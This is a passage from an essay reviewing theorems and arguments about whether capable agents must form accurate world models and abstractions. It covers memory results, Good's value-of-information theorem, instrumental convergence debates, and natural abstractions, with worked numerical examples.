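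Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that may be in any of several worlds and has to work out which. Suppose the agent must pass through a certain place to do well, and the right action there differs between two of the worlds. An agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must tend to arrive with different memories in each. For example, suppose the wrong action reduces the agent's total reward by 1, delays barely reduce it, and the agent always passes through the place. If its total is within 0.1 of the best possible in each world, someone who read its memory on arrival could tell which of the two worlds it was in at least 90% of the time.

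They illustrate this with a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork, with a possible goal at the end of each arm. The agent knows which goal to reach. In one world the "up" and "down" actions work normally, and in the other they do the opposite. After training, a simple classifier tried to identify the world from each agent's internal state at the fork:

| Agent | Success rate | World identified on later visits to the fork |
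|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 50% |
| Remembers a few recent steps | 88% | 97% |
| Recurrent network that sees positions | 75% | 97% |
| Recurrent network that sees positions and past actions | 78% | 100% |

An agent with no memory that had a label for the world in its input succeeded every time.

On the first visit the classifier did no better than chance, because nothing in the corridor distinguishes the two worlds. The agents with memory had to enter an arm, see where they went and come back. The test therefore doesn't quite meet the theorem's conditions, since no agent can know which action is right when it first reaches the fork. The memoryless agent also did much worse than the 50% it would have achieved by always choosing "up", so it failed partly because it was poorly trained. Still, the agents that learned the task did store which world they were in.

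Yamin and colleagues also prove that if an agent's memory is good enough to predict how well each action serves a set of simple test goals, it determines what each action will do next, as far as those tests can detect. In the grid, a decoder reading one recurrent network's memory mispredicted 17% of the moves at the fork, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common outcome. For the memoryless agent, the decoder did no better than that guess.

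### Modules and matching memories

Nayebi derives two further results about memory. If an agent's tests fall into separate blocks, such as some about weather and others about traffic, an agent with low average regret must remember the distinctions that matter in every block that comes up often enough. Nayebi calls this informational modularity. A single memory that mixes information about weather and traffic could meet this condition, so it does not require a separate component for each.

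The other result concerns two agents that face the same tests. Suppose their regret shrinks towards zero and neither remembers anything beyond what the clear-cut tests require. Nayebi proves that if the tests are rich enough, both agents sort their possible histories into exactly the same groups. For example, if every history makes rain either 90% or 10% likely and all the tests are bets on rain, each agent will have exactly two memory states, though the agents may label them differently.

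This result comes close to the sameness claim, but that claim is about agents with different goals, and these two agents have the same tests. The result also depends on the assumption that they remember nothing extra. If one also remembers what day it is, their memories no longer match.

### Models too large for the agent

The table of transition probabilities for a world of 20 coins and two actions has 2²⁰ × 2 × 2²⁰ entries, or about 2.2 trillion. An agent might not need the table if its world follows a simple law, as the Game of Life does. But in general an embedded agent cannot hold an accurate model of its whole world at the finest level of detail. How can the 2025 theorem apply to such an agent?

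One answer is that embedded agents are not that capable. The theorem implies that an agent without an accurate model must fail often at some deep goals. Richens and colleagues similarly conclude that an agent's ability to generalise in the real world depends on its ability to learn how the world works.

The set-up also fits embedded agents badly. In it, the agent's policy is not part of the environment, so nothing that happens can damage or rewrite it. The agent can also always return to any earlier state, which is not true of a robot that drives off a cliff.

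But an agent may not need to represent fine detail, mainly because its goals may not depend on it. Nayebi observes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states when the difference never affects its goals. For example, suppose an agent can press either of two buttons, and a new hidden coin toss after each press decides whether a light comes on. In one world, both buttons turn the light on if the coin lands heads. In another, the second button turns it on if the coin lands tails. Each button turns the light on half the time in both worlds, so an agent can be perfect at every goal without knowing which world it is in. Yamin and colleagues likewise note that a small set of tests identifies only coarse aspects of what actions do.

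Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, apply this idea to coarse actions. A planner for a robot arm, for example, can give instructions such as "pick up the orange block" and let a ready-made controller set the joint angles. They prove that an agent that can carry out a range of such instructions must have a partial world model, which predicts the results of an instruction only where the instruction is likely to work. The model covers picking up a block next to the robot's hand, but not one on the other side of the room.

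### When the goals are coarse

None of these papers proves a general result about goals that mention only coarse states. Below, we infer from the 2025 theorem roughly when it should extend to such goals.

Suppose the courier from the earlier example has goals that mention only cities. Suppose also that, for each action, her chance of ending up in each other city is the same from every street in her current city, which is the condition for merging states by their dynamics. The cities then form a smaller environment that meets all the theorem's requirements, and knowing which street she is on gives her no advantage. So if she does well at these goals, she must have an accurate model of how her actions move her between cities, but her choices needn't reveal anything about the streets. With five actions, a model of 100 cities has 50,000 probabilities, while a model of 100,000 streets has 50 billion.

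Now suppose a river divides one of the cities. The action "drive east" takes her to the next city 90% of the time from the east bank, but only 10% of the time from the west bank. No single probability is correct for a model that records only the city. Suppose her either-or goal is to succeed at most 12 times or more than 12 times in 25 attempts. She can make either option almost certain by choosing which bank to start from, so her choice of option no longer reveals anything about the probabilities.

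Yet she can do this only if she knows which bank she is on and which is better. Her goals are only about cities, but she has to track finer details than cities to achieve them. If she can't see which bank she is on, she has to remember evidence about it, as the agents in the grid had to remember what "up" did.

A small difference between the banks does less harm. If the two chances are 52% and 48%, the observer's estimate must fall within the theorem's usual error of the range from 0.48 to 0.52. At depth 51 and a failure rate of 0.1, this means between about 0.37 and 0.63. Deeper goals would reduce the usual error, but they would never make the range narrower than the gap between the two chances.

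So for the theorem to carry over, all the detailed states in a group must have nearly the same chance of leading to each of the other groups, whatever action the agent takes. These chances must also stay the same over time, and the agent must be able to return to each group and try again. If the chances within a group differ too much, the agent may have to split the group to do nearly as well as possible, and then perhaps split other groups that lead to it. A few splits might be enough in a nearly decomposable world, but in the country where every street leads to a few others at random, the splitting could continue until every street was its own group and the agent needed the full model.

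Even where coarse goals require a coarse model, a single detailed model could meet that requirement. For example, an agent could use a complete street map to calculate its chance of reaching each city. These theorems establish what information a capable agent needs, but not how quickly it must be able to use that information. They therefore support the necessity claim much more than the levels claim, which depends on the agent being short of time.

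## Whether good abstraction is an instrumental goal for most agents

An agent may have an accurate model because it worked to get one, or only because its designer put one there. Selection theorems, which prove what a capable agent must have, don't distinguish the two. The pursuit claim is partly about this difference, since it holds that agents with almost any goal will acquire, or work to acquire, accurate abstractions. The argument for it goes roughly like this:

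1. A better abstraction gives an agent better predictions for the same amount of computation.
2. Better predictions help with almost any goal.
3. Almost any capable agent therefore has a reason to acquire better abstractions.
4. So almost any capable agent will try to acquire them.

The first step is true almost by definition once we specify which queries the predictions have to answer. But it leaves out the computation needed to find the better abstraction. If an agent spends an hour finding a map that saves it one second per trip, it has to make 3,600 trips to recover that hour.

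### What free information is worth

The best support for the second step is I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that, under certain conditions, free information never lowers an agent's expected utility. Frank Ramsey had already proved something similar in an unpublished note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson as another forerunner.

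In one of Hosiasson's examples, a photographer has to decide whether to travel on Sunday to a country town where she can take pictures only if the weather is fine. Suppose the trip earns her £100 in fine weather and loses her £60 in rain, and each is equally likely. Staying at home earns nothing. She should go, because she will gain £20 on average.

Now suppose she can first hear a free forecast that is right 80% of the time, whatever the weather. If it predicts fine weather, the trip is worth 0.8 × £100 − 0.2 × £60 = £68 on average. If it predicts rain, the trip would lose her £28 on average, so she stays at home. Each forecast comes up half the time, so her expected gain is now £34, and the forecast is worth £14 to her.

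Good's proof generalises this comparison. Let f(j, k) be the probability of observing result k, multiplied by the expected utility of action j given that result. An agent that looks before it acts can choose the best action for each result separately. An agent that doesn't look has to choose one action for all of them. The theorem is that

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

The left side can't be smaller than the right side, because an agent that looks can still do the same thing whatever it sees. For the photographer, the left side is 34 + 0 = 34 and the right side is 34 − 14 = 20.

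The two sides are equal if the same action is best after every result. For example, a forecast that is right only 60% of the time is worth nothing to the photographer, because she goes even when it predicts rain, as the trip is still worth £4 on average. To be useful to her, a forecast has to be right more than 62.5% of the time.

Bostrom accepts a similar limit in his discussion of cognitive enhancement. He expects many agents to want better reasoning because it improves their decisions, but sees no general reason for them to want improvements they can't use. For example, an agent that thinks rain and no rain each have a 60% chance would pay 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains, and 60p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sold it both would take £1.20 and pay out £1. But an agent that never expects to meet such a bookmaker loses little by leaving its beliefs as they are.

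Some philosophers, called epistemic instrumentalists, hold that we have reason to believe what the evidence supports because doing so helps us achieve almost any goal (Sharadin, *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*). Good's theorem supports this idea, but only for agents whose decisions depend on the evidence.

### When knowing more does harm

The gains in Good's theorem are the ones the agent expects, by its own probabilities. Hosiasson showed that a better-informed gambler will actually do at least as well as a less-informed one if the gambler's probabilities match how often things happen. Without that assumption, she showed only that the gambler can expect to do at least as well.

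Suppose the photographer believes the forecast is right 80% of the time, but it is actually right only 40% of the time. She travels whenever it predicts fine weather, which is half of all Sundays, and makes £4 on average on those days, so she averages £2 a week. She would have averaged £20 if she had ignored the forecast. An agent can lose in the same way by adopting a new abstraction that it wrongly believes is more reliable than its old one. This is a particular danger for an embedded agent, which may be too small to hold a true hypothesis about its world.

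The information must also require no money or other resources to obtain and use. The photographer shouldn't pay £20 for a forecast that is worth £14. For a limited agent, almost all information takes capacity to store and to work out what follows from it. Bostrom gives the extreme example of the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain, which it no longer needs.

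Other agents can make even free information harmful. If robbers know that a bank clerk has no idea how to open the safe, they have no reason to threaten her. If she learns the combination for free and they find out, she is in more danger than before.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an agent that gives up something it values to stay ignorant. Sia is a superintelligent machine that wants only paperclips, and she will soon have to decide whether to give one away. A predictor that is never wrong has studied her program. It has already given her 100 paperclips if it predicted that she would give one away, and none otherwise. It will tell her its prediction unless she first gives it 90 paperclips.

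If Sia knows the prediction, she has nothing to gain by giving a paperclip away, so she will keep it. The predictor will have foreseen this, so she will have received nothing. If she doesn't know the prediction, she may reason that giving one away would be good news, because it would mean that she has already received 100. Evidential decision theory, one of the two main theories of rational choice, tells her to reason this way. If she expects her later self to do so, she will give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction, even though she could learn it without giving anything up, because she would end up with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9 paperclips instead of none.

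Sia would do better still if she could make a plan and keep to it. She would then refuse to hand over the 90, give away the one paperclip despite knowing the prediction, and end up with 99. So the harm comes from being both predictable and unable to commit herself.

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* rejects the theorem's unrestricted conclusion as clearly false and looks for the mistake in the proof's assumptions. One assumption is that looking at the evidence doesn't affect anything else that the agent's success depends on. Sia's case violates this assumption because what she receives depends on what she will know when she chooses. Wheeler describes it as Bayesian lore that in apparent exceptions like this, learning has a hidden disadvantage. Sia's case can be described that way, but then an agent can't tell from the price of information alone whether learning it has a disadvantage. The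 agent also has to know who will react if it learns the information.

### From free information to better abstractions

Good's theorem is about having more information, whereas an abstraction leaves information out. In the cases it covers, the theorem implies, if anything, that an agent with unlimited computation would never gain by using an abstraction instead of the full description.

The theorem does support one kind of improvement, where a new abstraction makes every distinction the old one made, and some others, without using more capacity. For example, the photographer might replace a forecast of "fine" or "wet" with one of "fine", "showers" or "heavy rain" that is just as easy to remember. The extra detail is free information, so it can't lower her expected utility.

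An agent that is already using all its capacity usually has to give something up to remember something new. If the photographer can remember only one fact about Sunday, she has to choose between the weather forecast and whether the trains are running. The forecast is probably more useful if she drives to outdoor jobs, but the trains matter more if she takes them to indoor jobs, so neither fact is the better choice across nearly all goals.

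Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds the same pattern in a more general setting. He represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. The value of any point in the tree is the expected utility of the best plan available from there. If one point offers every prospect that another offers, and some others too, then it is at least as good for any goal concerning the outcomes. In our example, the photographer without a forecast can go or stay. With a forecast, she can also go only if it predicts fine weather, or only if it predicts rain. Having these two extra plans can't make her worse off, whatever she wants to happen on Sunday.

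Tarsney counts information and cognitive enhancement as ways of gaining power, and finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal. But he proves that no convergent goal can rank all of an agent's options. When each of two options offers something the other doesn't, we can't predict the agent's choice without knowing more about what it wants. An agent with room in its model for the weather or the trains, but not both, faces such a choice. Tarsney thinks convergence will be a better guide to the behaviour of agents that have a good chance of near-absolute power, because they would have fewer trade-offs to make.

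### Having a use for something and going after it

The last step of the argument moves from having a reason to acting on it. The word "convergent" makes this look easier than it is, because people use it for any of the following:

- training or evolution favours agents that have good abstractions;
- good abstractions are useful to the agent itself;
- the agent spends resources on improving its abstractions.

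Training a neural network to sort photographs of birds into species may well give it good internal descriptions of beaks and wings, because versions without them make more mistakes. But the network never tries to improve those descriptions once training ends, and it probably has no goals of its own for them to serve. A person, on the other hand, may spend years improving her knowledge of medieval coins without expecting it to help her with anything else.

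A good abstraction can also be useful to an agent that doesn't try to get it. Bostrom infers that many agents will pursue his convergent goals because the goals would be useful to them, but Gallow argues that this doesn't follow. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he would rather keep the time it would take and he might fail. Similarly, he points out that we can't work out whether Sia will seek cognitive enhancement from its usefulness alone. We also have to know what she would have to give up to seek it, what the risks are, and what else she could do.

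Suppose Sia wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Better abstractions might make her a faster shopper, but developing them would delay your milk. So it can be irrational for an agent to pursue better abstractions even if it would benefit from having them.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that agents usually have several goals. Money would help him with many of his, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. For abstraction, the competing goal will often be more mundane, such as finishing a job on time. Thorstad also notes that many arguments for convergence depend on the assumption that artificial agents have goals and optimise for them, which may not be true. The bird classifier, for example, has good abstractions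 without having goals or optimising for them.

A defender of the pursuit claim could reply that thinking will have so little downside for a superintelligence that it will hardly ever be worth skipping. Gallow objects to replies of this kind because a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so we can't assume that thinking has little downside for Sia without assuming something about her desires. He is right that this doesn't depend only on intelligence, but we can measure how much time and energy a piece of thinking takes without knowing her goals. If it takes a millionth of a second, the delay will do little harm to most goals that people would think of giving her.

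Sharadin argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and that neither of the two kinds of account he considers supports the conclusion that almost any superintelligence would have a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. The claim that agents have some reason to improve their abstractions is much milder, so it may survive his argument. But it is milder partly because a reason can be very weak. If you want to stay dry, any chance of rain gives you a reason to carry an umbrella, but you may still sensibly leave it at home.

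How strongly an agent pursues better abstractions also matters. Thorstad emphasises that most people seek some money but hardly anyone seeks control of the world. An agent that checks its map once a year and one that devotes most of its computing power to better maps both pursue better abstractions, and we can't tell from the argument above which to expect.

### Goals picked at random

Gallow also tests the convergence thesis by asking what Sia would do if her desires were chosen at random from all possible desires. If she has two options with different expected consequences, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. So if she can either improve her abstractions or do something else, the chance that she will improve them is one half.

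With three or more options, Sia is more likely to choose some than others. On a further assumption about how we sample her desires, she is biased towards options that leave less to chance. Gallow remarks that cognitive enhancement, if anything, seems to leave more to chance, because Sia can't know which choices she will make once she is cleverer. Similarly, if the photographer ignores the forecast, she already knows that she will go, but if she plans to listen to it, she doesn't know where she will be on Sunday.

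Gallow also finds a bias towards options that lead to more choices later. This bias might favour better abstractions in some decisions, but he doesn't think it amounts to a general bias towards cognitive enhancement.

These results conflict with Tarsney's less than they seem to, because the two philosophers allow goals to be about different things. Gallow lets Sia care about every detail of what happens, including how she spends the next minute. A random desire is then as likely to favour a minute of thinking as to oppose it, whatever the thinking achieves. In Tarsney's framework only final outcomes matter, and an agent can often reach the same outcome by several routes, so an extra minute of thinking is neither good nor bad in itself.

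Tarsney's assumption seems to fit the agents people are likely to build better than Gallow's does. Gallow samples desires at random for the sake of argument, and he agrees that it is reasonable to expect an AI trained for a task to want to do it. Such an agent would usually care much more about succeeding than about how it spent its time thinking. But it might have only one task, and then most improvements to its abstractions would be useless to it.

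### When the useful picture is the wrong one

We have assumed so far that the abstractions an agent finds useful will also be accurate, but the psychologist Donald Hoffman and his co-authors deny this. According to their interface theory of perception, evolution shapes what animals see to suit their needs, not to match the world. They compare perception to a computer desktop, which is helpful because it hides how the machine works. For example, two files can appear in the same folder even if the computer stores them in quite different places.

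*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) explains the theory with a frog that lays its eggs in slightly salty pools. The eggs die if the water is too fresh or too salty. If the frog saw only "fresh" and "salty", it would confuse good pools with bad ones. It would do better seeing only "good for eggs" and "bad for eggs", although it then couldn't tell very fresh pools from very salty ones.

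Hoffman and his co-authors tested this idea with simulated evolution. Their agents chose between resources they could perceive only coarsely, and agents that gained more from their choices left more offspring. Agents whose perception was tuned to payoffs consistently took over the population, and those that perceived accurately nearly died out.

Berke and colleagues object that these agents had only one task. The same frogs might also need to find fly larvae, which are most nutritious in fresh water. Hoffman and a colleague had considered in 2012 whether having more needs would make perception accurate. They saw no principled reason why it would, but left the question open.

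A small calculation shows what is at stake. Number the levels of salt from 1 (freshest) to 11 (saltiest), and suppose that a pool's value for eggs is 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 or 0, which is one of Berke and colleagues' examples. Suppose also that its value for finding larvae is 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 5, 2, 0, 0 or 0, and that the frog has some third need for which these values run in the opposite order. The frog sees only two colours. It knows which colour is better on average for its current need, and picks a pool of that colour at random. If all levels are equally common and both colours are always available, it can expect to gain:

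| Levels that share one colour | Eggs | Larvae | Third need | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 8 | 17.6 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 12.7 |
| 3 to 6 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 12.6 | 14.9 |
| 1 to 5 | 11.0 | 17.6 | 16.3 | 15.0 |

Of these frogs, the one that singles out levels 4 to 8 does best if it only has to lay eggs. If it also has to find larvae, the frog that compromises between the two needs does best. With all three needs, the frog that separates fresher water from saltier water does slightly better than the others.

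Berke and colleagues ran a much larger version of this comparison. Each simulation began with 1,000 agents that saw each of 11 resources as one of two colours, assigned at random. The agents made 100 choices per generation, then reproduced in proportion to their gains, with occasional mutations. Berke and colleagues counted a way of seeing as accurate, or "veridical", if all the resources of one colour came before all those of the other. After 1,500 generations, they checked whether the most common way of seeing was accurate.

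With one task, the most common way of seeing was inaccurate in 92% of the simulations, much as Hoffman and his co-authors had found. Most of the exceptions seem to have been lucky, since the best resources for the task happened to lie at one end of the range. With five tasks, it was accurate in 12% of simulations. With 200 tasks it was accurate in most of them, and with 2,000 it was accurate in 97%. With 2,000 tasks, 82% of all the agents divided the resources as evenly as possible, into five low and six high or the reverse.

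This is good evidence that having many goals can favour accuracy, but only a very limited kind. An agent that sees only "low" and "high" can't tell resource 1 from resource 5. It keeps the order of the resources but loses most of the detail, so it uses an abstraction that happens to suit many purposes.

The result also depends on the tasks. Berke and colleagues used payoffs that varied smoothly along the range, so neighbouring resources usually had similar values. If each resource's payoff had been independent of its neighbours', the order would have been useless to the agents, and any division into groups of five and six would have done equally well on average. Having more goals therefore favours an accurate abstraction only if the abstraction captures a regularity those goals share.

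Berke and colleagues also assume that the agents always see the same colours, whatever they are trying to do. They acknowledge that this is controversial but defend it as a reasonable picture of human vision. In a visual illusion, for example, one line still looks longer than the other after you have measured them and found them equal. An agent that could change the colours it sees to suit each task could use an inaccurate picture every time and still do well. But to make the change, some part of the agent would have to receive more detail than any one of these pictures contained. An artificial agent that worked this way would need accurate information earlier in its processing, even if it discarded most of it before making a decision.

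The simulated agents inherited their perception, kept it for life, and never tried to improve it. So the simulations show that selection can favour accurate abstractions and that these are useful to an agent with many tasks, but not that such an agent would work to improve its abstractions.

### Where the pressure is strong and where it is weak

Whether an agent should improve its abstraction depends partly on how often it will use the improvement. If the improvement takes c units of reward to make and then gains the agent g each time it is used, it is worth making if the agent will use it more than c/g times. If the agent discounts later rewards by a factor of γ per step and would use the new abstraction at every step, the total gain is g/(1 − γ). Suppose c = 50 and g = 1. An agent with γ = 0.9 gains only 10 and shouldn't make the improvement, while one with γ = 0.99 gains 100 and should.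 A long future therefore favours improving the abstraction, as it favoured finer maps in the earlier comparison of fixed abstractions.

Having many goals helps in the same way, if one abstraction serves several of them. A courier who delivers to the whole city gets more use out of a good street map than one who delivers to a single office. But having many goals also gives the agent more other uses for its time, as Thorstad's example of the bank suggests. The pressure is strongest when the goals rely on the same facts and compete little for the agent's time.

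New circumstances also tend to increase the pressure on an agent to form good abstractions, because the ones that its designer or evolution provided may no longer fit. But if circumstances change too quickly, any new abstraction will be out of date before it has been useful enough to justify the effort of forming it. For example, learning the layout of a city's roads is worthwhile if the traffic changes every hour, but not if the roads themselves change that often.

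Bostrom argues that an agent would place a very high value on cognitive enhancement if it had fairly unbounded goals and was in a position to become the first superintelligence, and so to shape the future as it liked. This seems right if the agent is rational and recognises its opportunity. But almost everything in this special case favours investing in cognition, so it tells us little about agents in ordinary situations.

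An agent with one narrow task, like fetching milk, has little reason to improve its abstractions once they are good enough for that task. Limited computing power may also discourage an agent from looking for better abstractions, because the search uses computation. But such an agent also needs good abstractions more than other agents do, because it has no computation to spare for unnecessary detail.

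An agent can also rely on concepts that others have formed. Bostrom observes that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own. Someone who wants to know whether a mole is dangerous can ask a dermatologist instead of learning to classify moles. She still needs some abstractions to choose a good dermatologist and understand the answer, but they are much easier to acquire than the dermatologist's. An AI system that learns from human writing is in a similar position, because the words it learns already divide the world into categories such as tables, diseases and traffic jams. It has a reason to develop different concepts only where it expects the improvement to justify the effort.

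## Whether agents with different goals keep the same information

The claim that agents with different goals form the same abstractions is most interesting for agents that develop their own concepts instead of learning ours. But a plumber and a courier who map the same city leave out different things, so it is unclear why agents with even less in common would form the same abstractions.

Wentworth's answer is the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a summary and critique of his work, defines it as the hypothesis that small high-level summaries of the world exist and that many different cognitive systems learn to use them. In his AXRP interview, Wentworth separates the claim about the world from the claim about minds. He treats abstraction as mostly a matter of how the world is structured. It is a further claim that an agent's internal organisation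 comes to reflect this structure.

### Information at a distance

Wentworth starts from his point that noise wipes out most local detail before it travels far. Chan and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each of the cat's hairs moves. The same would be true for many goals other than survival.

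A star's pull on distant stars, for example, depends on its mass, position and momentum, not on the currents of plasma inside it. An agent whose goals don't concern the plasma, or anything close to it, has no reason to care about the star's state beyond this summary. Wentworth concludes that agents with very different goals will compete to control the same summaries.

His telephone theorem makes part of this precise. In a chain of variables X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, where each depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it, as in the children's game of telephone, the information that Xₙ carries about X₁ can't increase with n. It also can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Whatever remains in the limit passes down the chain without further loss. If each player whispers "yes" or "no" to the next, who mishears it 1% of the time, the tenth listener will have the original answer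 right 91% of the time, the hundredth 57%, and the five-hundredth almost exactly 50%, no better than guessing.

Chan and colleagues, who wrote out the first full proof, think the theorem shows less than Wentworth supposed. It doesn't address the size of the summary, although Wentworth had described as "basically proven" his claim that a summary much smaller than the system can represent whatever is relevant far away. It also covers only the limit of large distance. The speed of a turning gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise would erase information about it long before it reached another galaxy. Most useful abstractions would also be lost in the limit, and at the moderate distances where they survive, a good deal of other information may survive too.

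Wentworth extends the argument from distance in space to distance in time, and suggests that resources are the summary that matters for long-term plans. In a strategy game such as *StarCraft*, a player can eventually move her units anywhere and rebuild her buildings elsewhere. Their current positions therefore hardly affect what she can do much later, which depends mainly on her resources. If she is planning that far ahead, she should keep track of her resources whatever the plan is.

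This works best for things she can replace. A player who wants one particular building to survive to the end of the game can't treat it as interchangeable with what it cost. Wentworth's argument doesn't cover goals like this, which concern the details themselves. For the goals it does cover, it shows only that an agent needs no information beyond the summaries. A small agent may not have room for all the summaries, and then it has to choose which ones to keep.

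### What passes through a bottleneck

*Natural Abstraction* (2023), by the AI Alignment Forum contributor paulom, models this choice as a short game. An agent sees the state of the world, x, and writes itself a message. It then chooses an action, a, using only the message, and receives utility U(x, a). There are fewer possible messages than states or actions, so the message is a bottleneck. If the agent doesn't randomise what it writes, it sorts the states into groups, one for each message, and so chooses an abstraction. In the model, the agent then makes the best possible use of the message.

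If agents can have any goal, they have very little reason to keep the same information. With six equally likely states and two messages, there are 31 ways to sort the states into two groups, and each is the single best way for some goal. For any grouping, one such goal is a choice between two actions, where one earns a reward of 1 in the first group and 0 in the second, and the other does the reverse.

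In the statistician David Blackwell's ordering, one signal is at least as informative as another if every Bayesian decision-maker, whatever their goal, can expect at least as much utility from it, as QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* explains. Blackwell proved in 1951 that this happens exactly when someone could produce the second signal from the first, by processing it and perhaps adding noise, without looking at the world again. For example, someone with a forecast that is right 80% of the time can imitate one that is right 60% of the time by reversing it on a random third of days, so the 60% forecast can't be more useful for any goal.

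For messages without noise, Blackwell's condition requires one grouping to make every distinction that the other makes. Two different groupings with the same number of groups never meet it, so an agent that is already using all its messages can't change its grouping without making it worse for some goal. Containing more bits isn't enough to meet the condition either. A note of which of four platforms a train will leave from may contain twice as many bits as a note of whether it will rain, but it is useless to someone who only has to decide whether to take an umbrella.

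Different goals require more similar information if they can depend only on certain features of the world. Suppose that every goal depends only on how many heads there are among 20 coins. An agent with 21 messages can record the number, which is enough for any such goal. But an agent with only two messages has to choose. If it earns money by guessing whether the number is odd or even, it should record that, and if it has to guess whether there are more than ten heads, it should record that instead. More generally, paulom finds that if goals can depend in any way on a feature, one grouping works for all of them once there are enough messages to describe the feature fully, but with fewer messages no single grouping is best for all of them. This weakens the claim that agents with different goals keep the same information, since the aim was to understand agents with too little room.

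### A world that makes agents agree

Agents with different goals are more likely to keep the same information if they care only about results and can get the same result in several ways. A smaller version of one of paulom's examples shows how.

Suppose a drinks machine has two dials set at random, the left with two positions and the right with three. Each drink has five buttons, one for each position of each dial. A button that matches the left dial's position delivers the drink 99% of the time, and one that matches the right dial's position always delivers it. A button that doesn't match its dial's position delivers nothing.

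An agent with two messages should record the left dial, which gives it a 99% chance of getting its drink. None of the other 30 possible groupings gives it more than about 83%. This is true whether the agent wants tea or soup, so agents with different tastes all choose the same grouping.

An agent with three messages should record the right dial instead of the left, because it can then get its drink every time. The positions of the two dials are independent, so this agent's message contains no information about the smaller agent's. In this world, which dial an agent records depends on its capacity, not on which drink it wants.

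Now suppose we remove the right-dial buttons and label the right dial's three positions tea, coffee and soup. Each drink gets two new buttons, one for each position of the left dial. A button delivers its drink whenever the right dial points to that drink and the left dial is in the button's position, and never otherwise. With two messages, everyone still records the left dial. With three, a tea drinker uses the extra message to single out a setting in which the right dial points to tea, while a soup drinker singles out one for soup. They still agree on the distinction that matters most, and the one they disagree about raises their chances by less than 0.2 percentage points.

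paulom thinks practically useful natural abstractions would have to look like this second machine, where agents share a coarse abstraction early and gain little from the details on which they differ. But the example doesn't show that the real world is like that. As paulom says, if we deliberately force an environment to produce convergent abstractions, then we get them. The agreement also depends on the agents caring only about which drink they get. An agent that also cared which button it pressed might record something else, for the same reason that Gallow found so little convergence among goals that can concern every detail of what happens.

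One fact can be more useful than another for most goals, though not for all. Suppose that remembering one fact lets an agent get any of three drinks, while remembering another lets it get either of two others. If the agent's tastes are random and treat all five drinks alike, its favourite is among the first three 60% of the time, so the first fact is more often the better one to remember. paulom proves a general version. Suppose the results available with one message include a relabelled copy of those available with another. Then, for any distribution of goals that treats the relabelled results symmetrically, the first message is at least as valuable on average and at least as likely to be the best choice.

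The proof draws on Alex Turner's theorems on power-seeking, which concern agents that prefer states with more options. In this model, preferring natural abstractions means preferring to know whatever leaves the most options open. paulom calls the resulting principle, that some abstractions are usually preferred to others, "obviously true". A 60% majority still leaves considerable disagreement over which abstractions to prefer, and paulom says that only stronger versions of the principle would be of much practical use for AI alignment.

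Wentworth replies to the worry about capacity by pointing out that a person can reason about the DNA that all oak trees share without having memorised any of it. She knows that it exists, that two oaks will have nearly the same sequence, and that a laboratory could read it. So an agent may be able to use an abstraction that is too large for it to store. This seems right for DNA, where a short description is enough to pick out the sequence. paulom leaves open whether it works for concepts so complicated that an agent couldn't store a pointer to them or work out what follows from them.

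### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses prediction to study whether agents keep the same information. A latent variable is something a model uses to explain observations but that nobody observes directly, such as the bias of a coin. The paper examines when one agent can be sure that its latent variable is a function of another agent's.

Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of what the agents observe. A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

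- mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent once one knows Λ;
- redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

Temperature is their standard example. Any reasonably large chunk of a gas at equilibrium is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely. Given the temperature, the positions and velocities of the particles in one chunk provide almost no further information about those in another chunk some distance away.

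The main theorem is that any variable that meets the first condition determines any variable that meets the second. This is because the mediating variable accounts for everything the two halves of the observations share. If a fact can be worked out from either half alone, the halves share it, so it can be worked out from the mediating variable too.

Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each uses a latent variable that accounts for all the dependence between them. Alice's variable is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is natural. Bob might use X₁ itself as his variable, since X₁ accounts for everything it shares with X₂, or he might use X₂. For Alice's variable to be a function of Bob's in both cases, she must be able to work it out from either X₁ or X₂ alone, which is the second condition.

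Take a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Someone flips it 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Someone who knows the bias can't predict the second batch any better by looking at the first, so the first condition holds exactly. The second condition holds approximately, because either batch is enough to estimate the bias to within about three percentage points. So the bias is roughly a natural latent.

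Suppose Alice keeps an estimate of the coin's bias and Bob remembers all 1,000 flips in the first batch. Bob can compute Alice's estimate by counting the heads, but Alice can't reconstruct his flips from her estimate. The guarantee holds in only one direction, so Bob may keep much that Alice doesn't. Each variable determines the other only if both are natural.

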